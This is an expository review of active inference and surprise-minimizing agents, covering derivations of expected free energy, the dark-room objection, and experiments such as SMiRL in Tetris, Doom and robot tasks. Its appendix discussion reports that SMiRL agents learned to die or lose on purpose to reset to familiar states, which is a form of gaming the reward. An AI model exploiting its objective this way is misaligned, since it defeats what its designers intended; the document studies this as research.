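Defenders attribute an organism's prior preferences to natural selection. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that an organism's body and niche give it initial expectations about the states it should inhabit, and that these fit its viability conditions, the limits within which it can keep functioning. Everything else must then follow from minimizing prediction error over the long term. They consider this "highly testable", but as with the beetles, testing it requires an independent estimate of those expectations. In *Testable or bust*, Miłkowski and Litwin (2022) doubt that the theory is so constrained. They describe predictive processing as a universal modelling tool with an unrestricted number of degrees of freedom, and therefore a computational framework rather than a unifying theory.

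Selection is also an unreliable source of preferences for staying alive. Klein points out in his 2018 paper that existing and being well adapted are different things. A change in the environment can make an animal sterile without killing it, and evolution requires organisms to reproduce. Selection favoured the preferences that lead a Pacific salmon to stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die.

In machines, a designer usually supplies the preferences. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) describes several ways to do it. The designer can specify preferred observations, but these are hard to match when each observation is something as detailed as a camera image. Another option is to specify preferred internal states, or to infer them from preferred observations. The designer can also take a reward function from reinforcement learning and treat the reward r as the logarithm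 of a probability:

p(o) ∝ e^r

If reaching a charger earns a reward of 2 and everything else earns 0, the agent treats the charger as about 7.4 times as probable as any other outcome. This conversion lets researchers reuse rewards from existing test environments. Torresan and colleagues conclude that writing a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function, and that goal-directed behaviour does not emerge from minimizing free energy alone.

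A designer might hope to avoid specifying an agent's preferences by letting the agent learn them. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) introduces Pepper, a mechanism that accumulates preferences from experience without any reward. Junker and colleagues compare an agent that learns this way to a visitor in an Italian village with one restaurant. The visitor orders at random, notices that they have had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and starts to favour it. Eventually they conclude that they are the sort of creature that enjoys spaghetti, although its taste never affected what they ordered.

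Learned preferences of this kind raise the problem of the refitted model again. If the agent updates its preferences and its forecasts on the same evidence, the two will converge, and the agent will come to prefer the outcomes it usually gets.

### Four ways to write a goal

A designer who has chosen a goal must still decide how to express it. Torresan and colleagues tested four options in a three-by-three grid. Each agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. It could always see where it was but had to learn how its actions would move it. There were ten agents of each type, and each had 200 attempts of five time steps. Of the 256 possible sequences of four actions, only six lead to the goal.

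The preferences were either hard or soft, and were set with or without goal shaping. A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one tile, while a soft preference spreads it out, with more on tiles closer to the target. With goal shaping, the designer specifies a different target for each time step, so that the targets form a path. Without it, the target is always the final corner.

| Preferences | Performance | Learning |
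|---|---|---|
| Hard, with goal shaping | All ten agents succeeded on every attempt from the eighth onwards | Kept to one route |
| Soft, with goal shaping | Slower to learn, with occasional failures later on | Kept mainly to one route |
| Soft, without goal shaping | Sharp drop around attempt 50, then usually at least 60% of agents succeeding; on the goal tile 15% of the time | Eventually found all six routes |
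| Hard, without goal shaping | Similar, with a smaller drop; on the goal tile 14.2% of the time | Eventually found all six routes |

The figures of 15% and 14.2% are better than they look, because the shortest route takes four moves and even an agent that never fails is on the goal tile for only one time step in five (20%).

Agents with goal shaping performed best but learned the least about how actions change the world, since an agent that already has a path has little reason to explore others. Torresan and colleagues suggest that agents without goal shaping might cope better if a route were blocked, but their experiment did not test this, because the grid had no obstacles and never changed.

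The agents without goal shaping also sometimes rated failing plans above successful ones. Part of a plan's score is its risk, the divergence between where the agent expects to be and where it prefers to be. If the preference gives the goal tile a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01, the risk is 0.08 nats when the agent is certain it will be on the goal tile, 4.61 when it is certain it will be on a particular wrong tile, and only 1.91 when it considers all nine tiles equally likely.

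A familiar route crosses three wrong tiles before the goal, so its total risk is 13.9. A route the agent knows nothing about looks much better, with a total risk of 7.6. With hard goals and goal shaping, each tile on the familiar route is the preferred one when the agent reaches it, so its total risk falls to about 0.3.

Other parts of the calculation penalized the unfamiliar plans, though not always enough. The agents still usually reached the goal because they added up the support for each move across all their plans, and the successful plans agreed on moving down or right. An agent that tried an unfamiliar plan learned where it led. Torresan and colleagues therefore describe the risk term as an implicit drive to explore, in addition to the terms in expected free energy that reward information directly.

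## The reply that agents explore to reduce future surprise

In the examples so far, an agent leaves the dark room because the room conflicts with its preferences. Seth and colleagues give a different reason in their reply to Sun and Firestone. An agent that has to keep surprise low for a long time needs to know where food is, which places are safe and what its actions do. It can't learn any of this in the dark, so it should explore, even if this makes its life more surprising for a while.

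If this is right, even an agent that likes dark rooms has a reason to leave one. Seth and colleagues base the argument on expected free energy, the score for plans. They say this score rewards information only when the agent reasons about sequences of future events.

### Two forms of one score

Variational free energy was the average of ln q(s) − ln p(o,s), where s is a hidden state and o an observation. Expected free energy looks almost the same:

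G(π) = E[ln q(s|π) − ln p*(o,s)]

Here π is a plan and q(s|π) is what the agent believes about the hidden state if it follows the plan. The average, E, now also runs over observations, because the agent has not made them yet. The model p* contains the agent's preferences. It is the preferred probability of each observation, p*(o), multiplied by what the agent would believe after that observation, q(s|o,π). Substituting this product gives the first common form:

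G(π) = E[−ln p*(o)] − E[ln q(s|o,π) − ln q(s|π)]

The first term is the average surprise of the predicted observations, measured against the agent's preferences. The second is the expected information gain, or how much the agent expects the observations to change its beliefs. The agent picks the plan with the lowest score, so expected information gain counts in a plan's favour.

By Bayes' rule, the information gain also equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the part of that entropy that is only noise:

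information gain = H[q(o|π)] − E[H[p(o|s)]]

If we put this into the first form and collect the terms, we get the second form:

G(π) = KL[q(o|π) || p*(o)] + E[H[p(o|s)]]

The first term is risk, as in the grid experiment, but measured over observations. The second is ambiguity, which measures how noisy the observations would be even if the agent knew the hidden state. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (Kouw, 2026) gives both forms and the step between them.

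Suppose an agent plans to walk to a well that is equally likely to be full or dry. Its preferences give "water" a probability of 0.9 and "dry" 0.1. On a clear day it will see whether the well is full or dry. In thick fog it will think it sees water half the time, whether or not there is any.

| | Clear day | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprise under preferences | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Expected information gain | 0.69 | 0 |
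| **Surprise minus information gain** | **0.51** | **1.20** |
| Risk | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0.69 |
| **Risk plus ambiguity** | **0.51** | **1.20** |

Both forms favour the clear day by the same amount. The observations are equally varied in the fog, but the agent learns nothing from them, so neither form rewards variety alone.

The forms are exactly equal here because the preferences are over observations. Some designers instead define preferences and measure risk over hidden states. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) and *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2026) both show that the resulting score is never lower than the information form and can be higher. Two agents that both "minimize expected free energy" may therefore rank the same plans differently.

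An agent may also be unsure about the model itself, for example about what its actions do. The score then also includes terms for novelty, which is the information a plan would provide about the model's parameters. Torresan and colleagues use one novelty term for how states produce observations and another for how actions change states.

### A door worth opening once

A hypothetical agent is in a dark, warm room with a closed door. Its preferences concern only temperature, and they give "warm" a probability of 0.74 and "cold" 0.26. If it stays, it will certainly be warm, which has a surprise of 0.30 nats under those preferences, and it will learn nothing.

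Opening the door lets in a draught that leaves the agent cold 48% of the time, so the average cost is 0.52 × 0.30 + 0.48 × 1.35, or 0.80 nats. But behind the door is either a kitchen or a cupboard, with equal probability, and the agent will see which. This is worth ln 2, or 0.69 nats. (The agent doesn't mind which one it sees. This indifference adds the same constant to both plans, so we can leave it out.)

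| | Cost under preferences | Expected information gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Open the door for the first time | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Open it again, knowing what is there | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

An agent that explores to reduce future surprise will leave a dark room to see what is outside, even if it has no preference against being in the dark. Once it has looked, it goes back to the room and stays there. Curiosity can make the agent leave only while it has something left to learn, so we need its preferences to explain why it would stay away.

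A changing world delays this outcome. Suppose someone occasionally converts the kitchen into a cupboard or the reverse. The longer the agent stays in its room, the less sure it is of what is behind the door. Opening the door carries a penalty of 0.50 nats relative to staying, and the expected information gain offsets this when the agent thinks there is about a 20% chance of a change. The agent then looks again and goes back inside, so it would make regular inspections but still live in the dark room.

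### Information for later and information now

Seth and colleagues justify curiosity by its later benefits. We can test whether an agent needs the information term to seek those benefits by removing the term and seeing whether a far-sighted agent still opens the door.

Agents sometimes do explore to reduce future surprise. Suppose that the agent also prefers to have food nearby, and that living in a kitchen would reduce its surprise by 0.20 nats an hour compared with the dark room. Opening the door to look adds 0.50 nats once. There is an even chance of finding a kitchen, so looking reduces surprise by 0.10 nats an hour on average, which offsets the added surprise after five hours. An agent that plans more than five hours ahead will therefore open the door even without a reward for information.

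Suppose the agent knows that neither a kitchen nor a cupboard would be any better than its present room. Looking cannot reduce its future surprise, so an agent without the information term stays where it is, while an agent with the term still opens the door. The second agent explores just to learn what is there, as some animals may, but that isn't the reason Seth and colleagues gave.

Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, explains how the two kinds of exploration are related. An optimal planner takes into account that it will make new observations and act on them, so it can form plans such as "if it's a kitchen, move in; otherwise, come back". The usual active-inference planner scores fixed sequences of actions and predicts its future beliefs as though no new observations would arrive, so it leaves out the practical value of learning.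 Wei proves that the information term makes up for part of this omission and derives a bound on the remaining loss.

It seems to us that the best reason to include the information-gain term in an engineered agent is that it takes less computation than working out what the information will be good for. Kouw's experiments show how much an agent can lose if it neither has such a term nor works out the information's value. The task was to find a reward in the left or right arm of a T-shaped maze, and a cue elsewhere in the maze showed which arm was correct. An agent minimizing expected free energy visited the cue in all 200 trials and always reached the rewarding arm. A planner that assumed its uncertainty would clear up without any effort to seek information reached it in only 82% of trials.

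But Wei warns that with such a substitute, the agent may be "distracted" from its task by collecting information. In an ordinary planning problem, the agent is generally better off the more certain it is. The information term works against this by making places the agent doesn't understand attractive in themselves, because it can only collect information where it is uncertain.

### Where the information term comes from

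Seth and colleagues say that the information-seeking terms "arise naturally out of the mathematical formalism". Three of the four had already examined this question that year in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020), and their answer there supports the reply less well. The paper begins with the standard argument for the score, which is that all of an organism's states, including those that determine its plans, must change so as to minimize free energy. The organism must therefore expect to choose plans that minimize free energy in the future, or it would not be a free-energy minimizer.

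The argument does not specify which quantity counts as the free energy of the future. Millidge and colleagues think that it should keep the two main properties of variational free energy: it should measure a divergence between the agent's beliefs and its model, and it should never be lower than surprise. They propose this quantity:

free energy of the future = E[ln q(s|o,π) − ln p*(o,s)]

It differs from expected free energy in one place. The first term contains the agent's beliefs after the observation, where expected free energy has its beliefs before the observation. This small change removes the reward for information. The two scores are related by:

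expected free energy = free energy of the future − expected information gain

In the door example, the free energy of the future is 0.30 if the agent stays and 0.80 if it opens the door, so it stays. Expected free energy subtracts an information term of 0.69 from the value for opening the door, reducing it to 0.11, so the agent opens the door. Millidge and colleagues conclude that this term is there "by construction".

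They also argue that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, because one way of splitting it into two terms makes one of them a penalty on information gain. In the door example, an equal and opposite amount in the other term cancels that penalty, so the agent is indifferent to information and still has no reason to get up.

A second problem is that minimizing expected free energy can increase surprise. Unlike variational free energy, expected free energy is normally lower than the expected surprise, by the amount of the information gain. The agent at the door lowers its expected free energy from 0.30 to 0.11 by choosing the plan with an average surprise of 0.80.

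Millidge and colleagues do not object to using expected free energy to build agents, and they leave open whether the older, continuous-time version of the theory might supply a better derivation. They also offer a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between everything the agent predicts and everything it prefers:

KL[q(o,s|π) || p*(o,s)]

This quantity contains the same information term and becomes ordinary variational free energy once the observation arrives, so the agent can use it for both perception and planning. Seth and colleagues mention that researchers can use different free-energy quantities and test them against behaviour, so their word "naturally" may be easier to defend for this one.

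However, the replacement also rewards noisy observations, which is a weakness, because it equals expected free energy minus ambiguity. At the well, it gives the clear day and the fog the same score, 0.51, because the benefit of seeing clearly and the benefit of seeing noise cancel out. An agent that uses it will seek varied observations when its preferences are varied, whether or not those observations are informative.

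Kenny reaches a similar conclusion by trying to calculate the expected value of variational free energy directly. The usual derivation relies on two approximations. The first treats the agent's beliefs after a future observation as equal to its beliefs before that observation. The second replaces the agent's model with the product of its preferences and its future beliefs. Kenny points out that together these approximations make states and observations independent, so the information gain, which is the term that is supposed to reward learning, is zero.

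Without the approximations, Kenny obtains the risk over states plus the entropy of the predicted observations. This version penalizes unpredictable observations, so an agent's uncertainty about whether it will see a kitchen or a cupboard would now count against opening the door. This brings back the original dark-room objection.

Kenny's own proposal drops that entropy and keeps only a divergence between the agent's predictions and its model. Perception and action then minimize the same kind of quantity. Standard algorithms are guaranteed to lower this quantity at every update, but they have no such guarantee for expected free energy. Kenny shows that minimizing the divergence tends to increase information gain but doesn't guarantee it. The paper contains no experiments, so we don't yet know how curious such an agent would be in practice.

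Defenders have responded with their own derivations. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) traces the form of expected free energy to the path-based version of the free energy principle. It describes expected free energy as expected information gain plus costs or constraints, treating preferences as an addition to curiosity. On this view, an agent that minimizes expected free energy both makes optimal decisions and designs optimal experiments. But the path-based version needs extra assumptions to interpret a system's paths as inference, and a derivation of curiosity from it would depend on those assumptions too.

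de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, take another route. They prove that planning with expected free energy "arises naturally" from minimizing ordinary variational free energy, provided that the agent's model includes certain "epistemic priors". One of these makes plans more probable if they keep many future states open. Another favours states that produce clear observations, and the last favours observations that teach the agent about its model's parameters. The minimized quantity is then the average expected free energy plus a cost for complexity.

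The theorem is useful to engineers because it lets an agent plan with the same algorithms it uses to perceive. It is less convincing as an answer to Millidge and colleagues, because Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) chose the epistemic priors to produce the information terms. In the revised version of their paper, they describe these priors as "necessary and sufficient" for the information-gathering that sets active inference apart from ordinary planning by inference. If the priors are necessary, an agent that minimizes free energy without them does not gather information in this way. The priors are also unusual because they depend on the agent's current beliefs, whereas a prior normally describes the world.

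Averaging over future observations means that expected free energy is no longer a divergence. Kouw, a co-author of the 2025 version, shows that restoring the missing piece makes the ambiguity term vanish and leaves only the pursuit of the goal. Kouw then explicitly adds curiosity back as a separate requirement that the agent's plans yield at least a certain amount of information. The algorithm calculates how much weight information needs to meet this requirement. A weight of 1 reproduces expected free energy exactly, and a weight of 0 removes curiosity.

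These papers differ less in their algebra than in what they call it. Every derivation except the path-based argument adds a term, a prior or a constraint to get a dependable reward for information. A curious robot can work equally well either way, but the addition matters for the dark-room problem because Seth and colleagues wanted curiosity to follow from minimizing surprise over a long period. It does follow when the information has a later use, but curiosity for its own sake has to be supplied by evolution or a designer, just like a preference for being fed.

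### When exploring is dangerous

How curious an agent is also depends on how sharp its preferences are, meaning how much of the probability they put on a few outcomes. Information gain does not change if we sharpen the preferences, but the cost of missing the preferred outcome rises. Here is the door again, with the same draught and different preferences for warmth:

| Preferred probability of "warm" | Score for staying | Score for opening the door | Choice |
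|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.00 | Open |
| 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.11 | Open |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.47 | Stay |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.52 | Stay |

The agent stops exploring when its preference for warmth reaches about 0.81. At that strength or above, it stays in the dark permanently to avoid a draught that would not harm it.

Kouw makes this relation explicit by setting the amount of information an agent must seek equal to the entropy of its preferences. An agent that is indifferent between two outcomes must seek 0.69 nats of information, whereas one whose preferences put 99% probability on one of them must seek only 0.06. Indifference about any feature of the observations adds to the entropy, so a designer who leaves many features unspecified will get a more curious agent, perhaps without intending to.

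Suppose the door is also loose on its hinges, with a 1% chance of falling and destroying the agent. Without this risk, opening the door beat staying by 0.19 nats. If the agent's preferences assign destruction a probability of one in a thousand, the value used for a loss in Kouw's maze experiments, destruction has a surprise of 6.91 nats. A 1% chance of it reduces the advantage of opening the door by only 0.07 nats, so the agent still opens it. It would accept a risk of almost 3% to find out whether there is a cupboard on the other side.

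For the agent to refuse a 1% risk of destruction in this one-step calculation, the designer would have to set the preferred probability of destruction below about six in a billion. A little curiosity can outweigh a setting of one in a thousand because its logarithm is small in magnitude, even though the setting may look like a strong preference for survival.

Planning further ahead helps here. If the agent's model treats destruction as permanent, the plan incurs the extra 0.07 at every later step too, and three steps are enough to make the agent stay. A designer can also make the preference about survival very sharp and the preferences about comfort loose, so that the agent tolerates draughts but avoids falling doors.

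Both measures work only for dangers that the agent's model includes. An agent that has never come across a loose door will not account for the risk of one, and information gain tends to be greatest where the agent knows least. Some planners also underestimate risks that their models do include. Nuijten and colleagues describe this problem, which they call optimistic inference, in planners that infer which actions would probably have led to success. Because such a planner assumes success, it gives too much weight to futures in which chance events turn out well, including events it cannot control.

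Staying put can be fatal too. If the dark room's food will run out in a week, an agent that has never opened the door won't know where to find more. Taking a 1% risk by exploring now may then be much safer than searching after the food is gone. Curiosity therefore protects an agent only when the information it seeks is likely to help it survive, which the information term does not measure. The term gives the same 0.69 nats for learning which of two rooms contains food as for learning which of two colours someone has painted the wall.

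In *Curiosity is Knowledge*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) study how much weight an agent should give to information. Their agent multiplies the expected information gain by a curiosity coefficient and subtracts the expected cost. They prove that if the coefficient is high enough, the agent's beliefs converge on the truth and its total losses stay within a bound. The threshold is the lowest ratio of expected cost to information gain among the available actions.

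If we count only the extra penalty for opening the door, this ratio is 0.50/0.69, or 0.72. Expected free energy uses a weight of 1, which is above this threshold. Once the agent knows what is behind the door, the gain is zero, so no weight is high enough. Li and colleagues warn that too much curiosity can make an agent neglect its goals and suffer "catastrophic regret". A larger coefficient raises their bound on the agent's losses and can slow its learning.

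These guarantees apply to an agent that chooses which experiment to run next, but not to one that can die. The proofs assume that the agent can keep choosing from the same options after every mistake and so has time to make up for early losses, whereas an agent under a fallen door has no later choices. Li and colleagues suggest raising the coefficient when the agent is very uncertain. This is sensible in a laboratory, but where some unknown things are lethal, it would lead the agent to take more risks when it knows little about what could kill it.

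## Experiments with agents that minimize surprise and have no written preferences

The designer of the agent that opened the door gave it a preference for warmth and a reward for information. Several research groups have built agents with neither. These agents measure surprise only against their recent experience, and they act to make their next experience resemble the previous ones. Thornton expected an agent like this to end up in a dark room.

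These agents also differ from an active-inference agent with flat preferences, which, as *Active inference* points out, would still seek information.

### How SMiRL works

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, introduced the best-known agent of this kind. The name stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". Training consists of many episodes, each a single run of a game or simulation:

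1. The episode begins with an empty record of visited states.
2. The agent acts, and the world moves to a new state, s.
3. The agent receives a reward of log p(s), where p is a probability distribution fitted to the states it has visited so far in this episode. This reward is surprise with the sign reversed, so familiar states earn more.
4. The program adds s to the record and refits p.
5. After a batch of episodes, a standard learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to earn more reward over a whole episode.

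The policy takes the current p, the state and the time as inputs, so the agent can learn that its actions affect what will be familiar later. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in changeable weather. Building a shelter is unfamiliar at first, but once inside, the robot sees much the same thing all the time.

In Tetris, p consists of the fraction of past states in which each square of the board was filled. A square that has been empty in 95% of past states adds 0.05 nats of surprise when it is empty again and 3.00 nats when it is filled. The surprise of the whole board is the sum over its 40 squares.

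### Tetris, Doom and a robot on a pedestal

Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with agents that received the true task reward and with agents trained to seek novelty by one of two methods, ICM or RND. ICM rewards an agent for failing to predict the results of its actions, and RND rewards it for observations that a trained network does not yet recognize.

The Tetris board was four squares wide and ten high, with pieces of three squares. After 3,000 rounds of training, SMiRL played almost perfectly and without deaths, matching an agent trained specifically to avoid losing. The novelty-seeking agents built increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their scores got worse.

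In two scenes from the shooting game Doom, enemies threw fireballs at the agent. SMiRL learned to dodge them, while the novelty seekers again got worse with training. These results and the Tetris results are averages over six runs.

The remaining tasks used a simulated two-legged robot, with twelve runs per method. In three of them, the robot started out sliding towards a cliff, stood on a treadmill moving backwards at one metre per second, or balanced on a pedestal while boxes flew at it. SMiRL reduced falls in all three. The robot braced itself at the cliff edge. On the treadmill it jumped forward, but it learned a good walking gait only after the researchers added a reward for novelty. Agents that sought only novelty jumped off the cliff and the pedestal, which let them fall in many different ways. In the fourth task, adding SMiRL's reward helped a robot already rewarded for walking to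 learn faster and fall less.

Minimizing surprise leads agents to survive in these worlds because dangerous events produce unusual observations. If the Tetris board keeps filling up and emptying, so that each square is filled half the time, the average surprise is 0.69 nats per square, or about 28 nats for the board. If each square is filled only 5% of the time, the average for the board is about 8 nats. New pieces keep arriving, so the agent can keep the board that empty only by clearing rows. Fireballs and falls are also surprising, because a fireball changes much of the screen and a falling robot passes through poses it has not held before.

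The agent avoids unusual states, and survival is a by-product. If a poison slowly damaged the robot without changing its recorded state, SMiRL would give the robot no reason to avoid it. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's behaviour depends strongly on which observations the designer includes.

They also made SMiRL imitate chosen patterns, such as a checkerboard of Tetris blocks, by putting those patterns in the record before the episode began. This amounts to writing a preference, although the preference should weaken as the agent's own experience accumulates.

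### The haunted house

One experiment tested whether a surprise minimizer will accept surprise now to have less later. The agent starts on the left of a map, pursued by enemies. A safe room, which the enemies cannot enter, is on the right. To reach it, the agent has to search unfamiliar surroundings for doors whose positions change in every episode.

SMiRL alone did not reach the safe room. Berseth and colleagues then added a bonus for visiting places the agent had rarely been. With the bonus, the agent learned to search for the doors, and its surprise was higher early in the episode and much lower afterwards.

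This supports part of the reply by Seth and colleagues, since exploring did reduce the agent's total surprise over a long enough period. But minimizing surprise did not make the agent start exploring. The algorithm could not learn the benefit of going to the safe room until the agent had been there, and the agent needed a separate reward for novelty to reach it.

Nothing happens in the safe room. An agent that stays there counts as a success because the designer put enemies outside. Without the enemies, the same behaviour would be the failure that the dark-room objection predicts.

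### Stable and unstable worlds

Berseth and colleagues call a world unstable if disruptive events keep happening even when the agent does nothing purposeful, and they chose tasks set in such worlds. They write that in static worlds SMiRL "may trivially find low entropy policies", for example by doing nothing.

To measure instability, they compared the entropy of the states reached by SMiRL, by the novelty-seeking agent RND and by an agent acting at random. The last column below shows the sum of the two differences. A negative total means there was more entropy to remove than to add.

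| World | RND minus random | SMiRL minus random | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, Defend the Line | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom, Take Cover | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Carnival (Atari) | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| River Raid (Atari) | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

They expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games, which lack the large negative totals of their own tasks. In River Raid, SMiRL even ended with more entropy than the random agent.

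In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, agents learn their preferences from experience. In a constant world, they form firm preferences and settle down to satisfy them. In a volatile world, they remain unsure what they prefer and keep exploring, whereas SMiRL agents try to make such a world less volatile.

### What happens after death

An appendix to the SMiRL paper reports that the agents did not always try to survive. In Doom, they learned to end the episode as soon as possible, "so the agent would return to a similar initial state". The researchers prevented this by training in god mode, where the player cannot die. In Tetris, the agent could lose quickly by stacking pieces in a single tower, which kept entropy low. The researchers added "soft resets", which clear the board after a loss but continue the same episode and record.

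The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so in a game like Tetris every further step can only lower the agent's total reward. Suppose an agent is 100 steps into an episode of 1,000, and ordinary life has a surprise of 0.5 nats per step. How attractive death is depends on what the designer makes happen next:

| What the agent does | What follows | Surprise over the remaining 900 steps (nats) |
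|---|---|---|
| Lives | Ordinary life | 450 |
| Dies | The episode ends | 0 |
| Dies | One unchanging state | About 320 |
| Dies | A new life in the same episode | 450, plus the surprise of restarting |

For the unchanging state, the calculation gives being dead a probability of k/(100 + k) at the kth step after death. Surprise is therefore 4.6 nats at the first step and falls toward zero as k grows.

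The restart is the only one of the three ways to code death that makes dying worse than living, and it is the least like real death. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) defines death for an embodied agent as a terminal or "absorbing" state, in which its sensors, policy and actuators no longer work and no action leads out. This matches the second row of the table if we count surprise only while the sensors work, and the third if we keep recording the state of the body. In both cases the agent would do better to die. The Tetris result therefore shows that SMiRL learned to avoid losing when every loss led to another game.

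The incentive can also reverse when the states are continuous, because a probability density can be greater than 1 and its logarithm positive. For the robot, each variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ contributes this to the reward:

−ln σ − (s − μ)²/2σ²

Suppose the speed of one limb varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second and is currently one standard deviation from its mean. It contributes 2.30 − 0.50, or 1.80, to the reward, so continuing to live is rewarding. In centimetres per second, the standard deviation is 10 and the contribution is −2.80. If episodes ended at death, a change of units could turn an agent that learns to prolong them into one that learns to end them. Berseth and colleagues repeated the robot tasks with episodes of fixed length, where this problem cannot arise. The robot still fell less on the cliff and the pedestal, though it had difficulty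 learning the treadmill task.

Agents that maximize entropy have the opposite bias. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) relates several objectives to entropy maximization, including active inference and maximum path occupancy. An agent that purely maximized entropy would avoid an unchanging death because dying would end all later variety. But if the designer let its dead body drift unpredictably, the agent could seek death.

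### A formal definition of a dark room

Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, proved when a surprise minimizer gets stuck. They separate the hidden state s, such as which room the agent is in, from the observation o, and assume that no two states can produce the same observation. The entropy of the agent's observations then splits into two parts:

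H(o) = E[H(o|s)] + H(s)

The first part is the average noise of the states the agent visits, and the second measures how widely it spreads its time among them. A dark room is a state with the lowest noise, H(o|s), of any state. An agent that stays in one dark room permanently makes the first part as low as possible and the second part zero, so no other behaviour gives its observations lower entropy.

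By this definition, a brightly lit room with a still picture on the wall can be a dark room. Every world with finitely many states, however noisy, has at least one dark room.

An agent that maximizes the entropy of its observations has the opposite problem, often called the noisy-TV problem. If it can divide its time freely, the share it spends in each state is proportional to e^H(o|s). With three silent rooms and a fourth whose flashing lights produce 3 nats of entropy, the agent spends 87% of its time watching the lights.

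Fickinger and colleagues' remedy is to have two policies take turns controlling one body. The Control policy receives SMiRL's reward. The Explore policy receives the negative of the reward Control earns on its next turn, so it does best by leaving the body somewhere Control will find surprising and hard to escape. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the game takes the agent to within T steps of every state if Control can always reach a dark room in exactly T steps and some related conditions hold. The proof therefore applies only to worlds with dark rooms spread throughout them.

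In a simulated world of four rooms, some empty and some with flashing lights, SMiRL stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face a wall. The two-policy agent visited all four rooms during training. In another world, with one quiet room and one noisy room, Control first learned to go to the quiet room. Explore learned to take the agent back to the far side of the noisy room, and Control then learned to shut the door. The researchers ran each method six times and compared the top three runs, so these comparisons show the methods at their best.

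A surprise minimizer can also act to make its surroundings darker. When the researchers provided a switch that stopped the flashing lights, SMiRL and the two-policy agent learned to use it, but RND did not.

Fickinger and colleagues expect surprise minimizers to avoid dying in games because death causes "an unexpected jump back to the starting state". In Doom, however, SMiRL had sought death because it would return the agent to that state. Their Atari and Doom agents also began a new record after each lost life, so the program no longer compared the new life with the old one. This should make the jump much less surprising.

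### Choosing between more surprise and less

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent choose its objective. Before each episode, an algorithm of the kind used for choosing between slot machines picks either SMiRL's reward or its opposite. It favours whichever choice has moved the entropy of the agent's states further from that of a random agent:

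feedback = |H(agent) − H(random)| / H(random)

For example, if a random agent has an entropy of 10 and the adaptive agent can lower it to 8 or raise it to 16, the feedback is 0.2 for lowering it and 0.6 for raising it. The algorithm will therefore mostly choose to raise it.

The experiments included a static maze with one exit and a field of randomly moving butterflies. In the maze, an agent that only minimized surprise stood still, as the dark-room objection predicts. In the field, this kind of agent caught butterflies, because a caught butterfly no longer flies around. An adaptive agent, which chose whether to raise or lower entropy, raised it in the maze and found the exit. It lowered entropy in Tetris and in a large butterfly field, where it caught more than half the butterflies.

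In a small field, however, the agent learned to avoid butterflies, because it could change entropy about as much by avoiding them as by catching them. The feedback measures the agent's control over entropy, and an agent can have a lot of that control without doing anything useful or safe.

Hugessen and colleagues tested a surprise minimizer in the Atari game Freeway, where the player scores by crossing a busy road, and it scored zero. Fickinger and colleagues had reported that SMiRL did best there of all their methods. The two groups used different learning algorithms and selected their runs differently, so a single result is weak evidence about surprise minimization in general.

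Hugessen and colleagues subtracted a running average from the reward during training, so a step with average surprise earned about zero instead of a negative amount. If episodes can end early, this also bears on survival, because it removes much of the agent's incentive to end them.

### Newer tests

In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) repeated the maze and butterfly tests on small grids, with 15 runs per method. They also tested their own agent, PRIME, which receives a reward for information about how the world works and a penalty for randomness it cannot learn to predict.

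| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best rate of reaching the maze exit |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| RND | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 93% |

SMiRL almost never left the maze, and it caught only slightly more butterflies than an agent moving at random. Furutanpey and Dustdar point out that Friston's reply to the dark-room problem does not apply to an agent without preferences. PRIME did reasonably well in both worlds with the same settings, but so did RND, which is several years older.

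The exit rates are each method's best during training, and none of the agents without a task reward sustained its best rate. By the end, PRIME reached the exit only 4% of the time, whereas the agent rewarded for reaching it still always did so in 14 of 15 runs. Like the agent that looked behind the door once and went back to its room, PRIME had nothing left to learn. Furutanpey and Dustdar predicted this decline. They say the dark-room problem does not arise for PRIME because nothing rewards it for staying in familiar states. But once PRIME has learned everything it can, only the penalty for randomness remains, and that penalty would favour a quiet room over a noisy one.

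*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether avoiding surprise makes an agent cautious. Eight thirsty mice crossed an arena to reach water while a robot chased them and blasted them with air. Simulated agents trained on a copy of the task, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a blast. The mice hesitated near the entrance in about 28% of runs, while a standard agent never did. Adding a SMiRL-style term to the reward did not make the agent hesitate.

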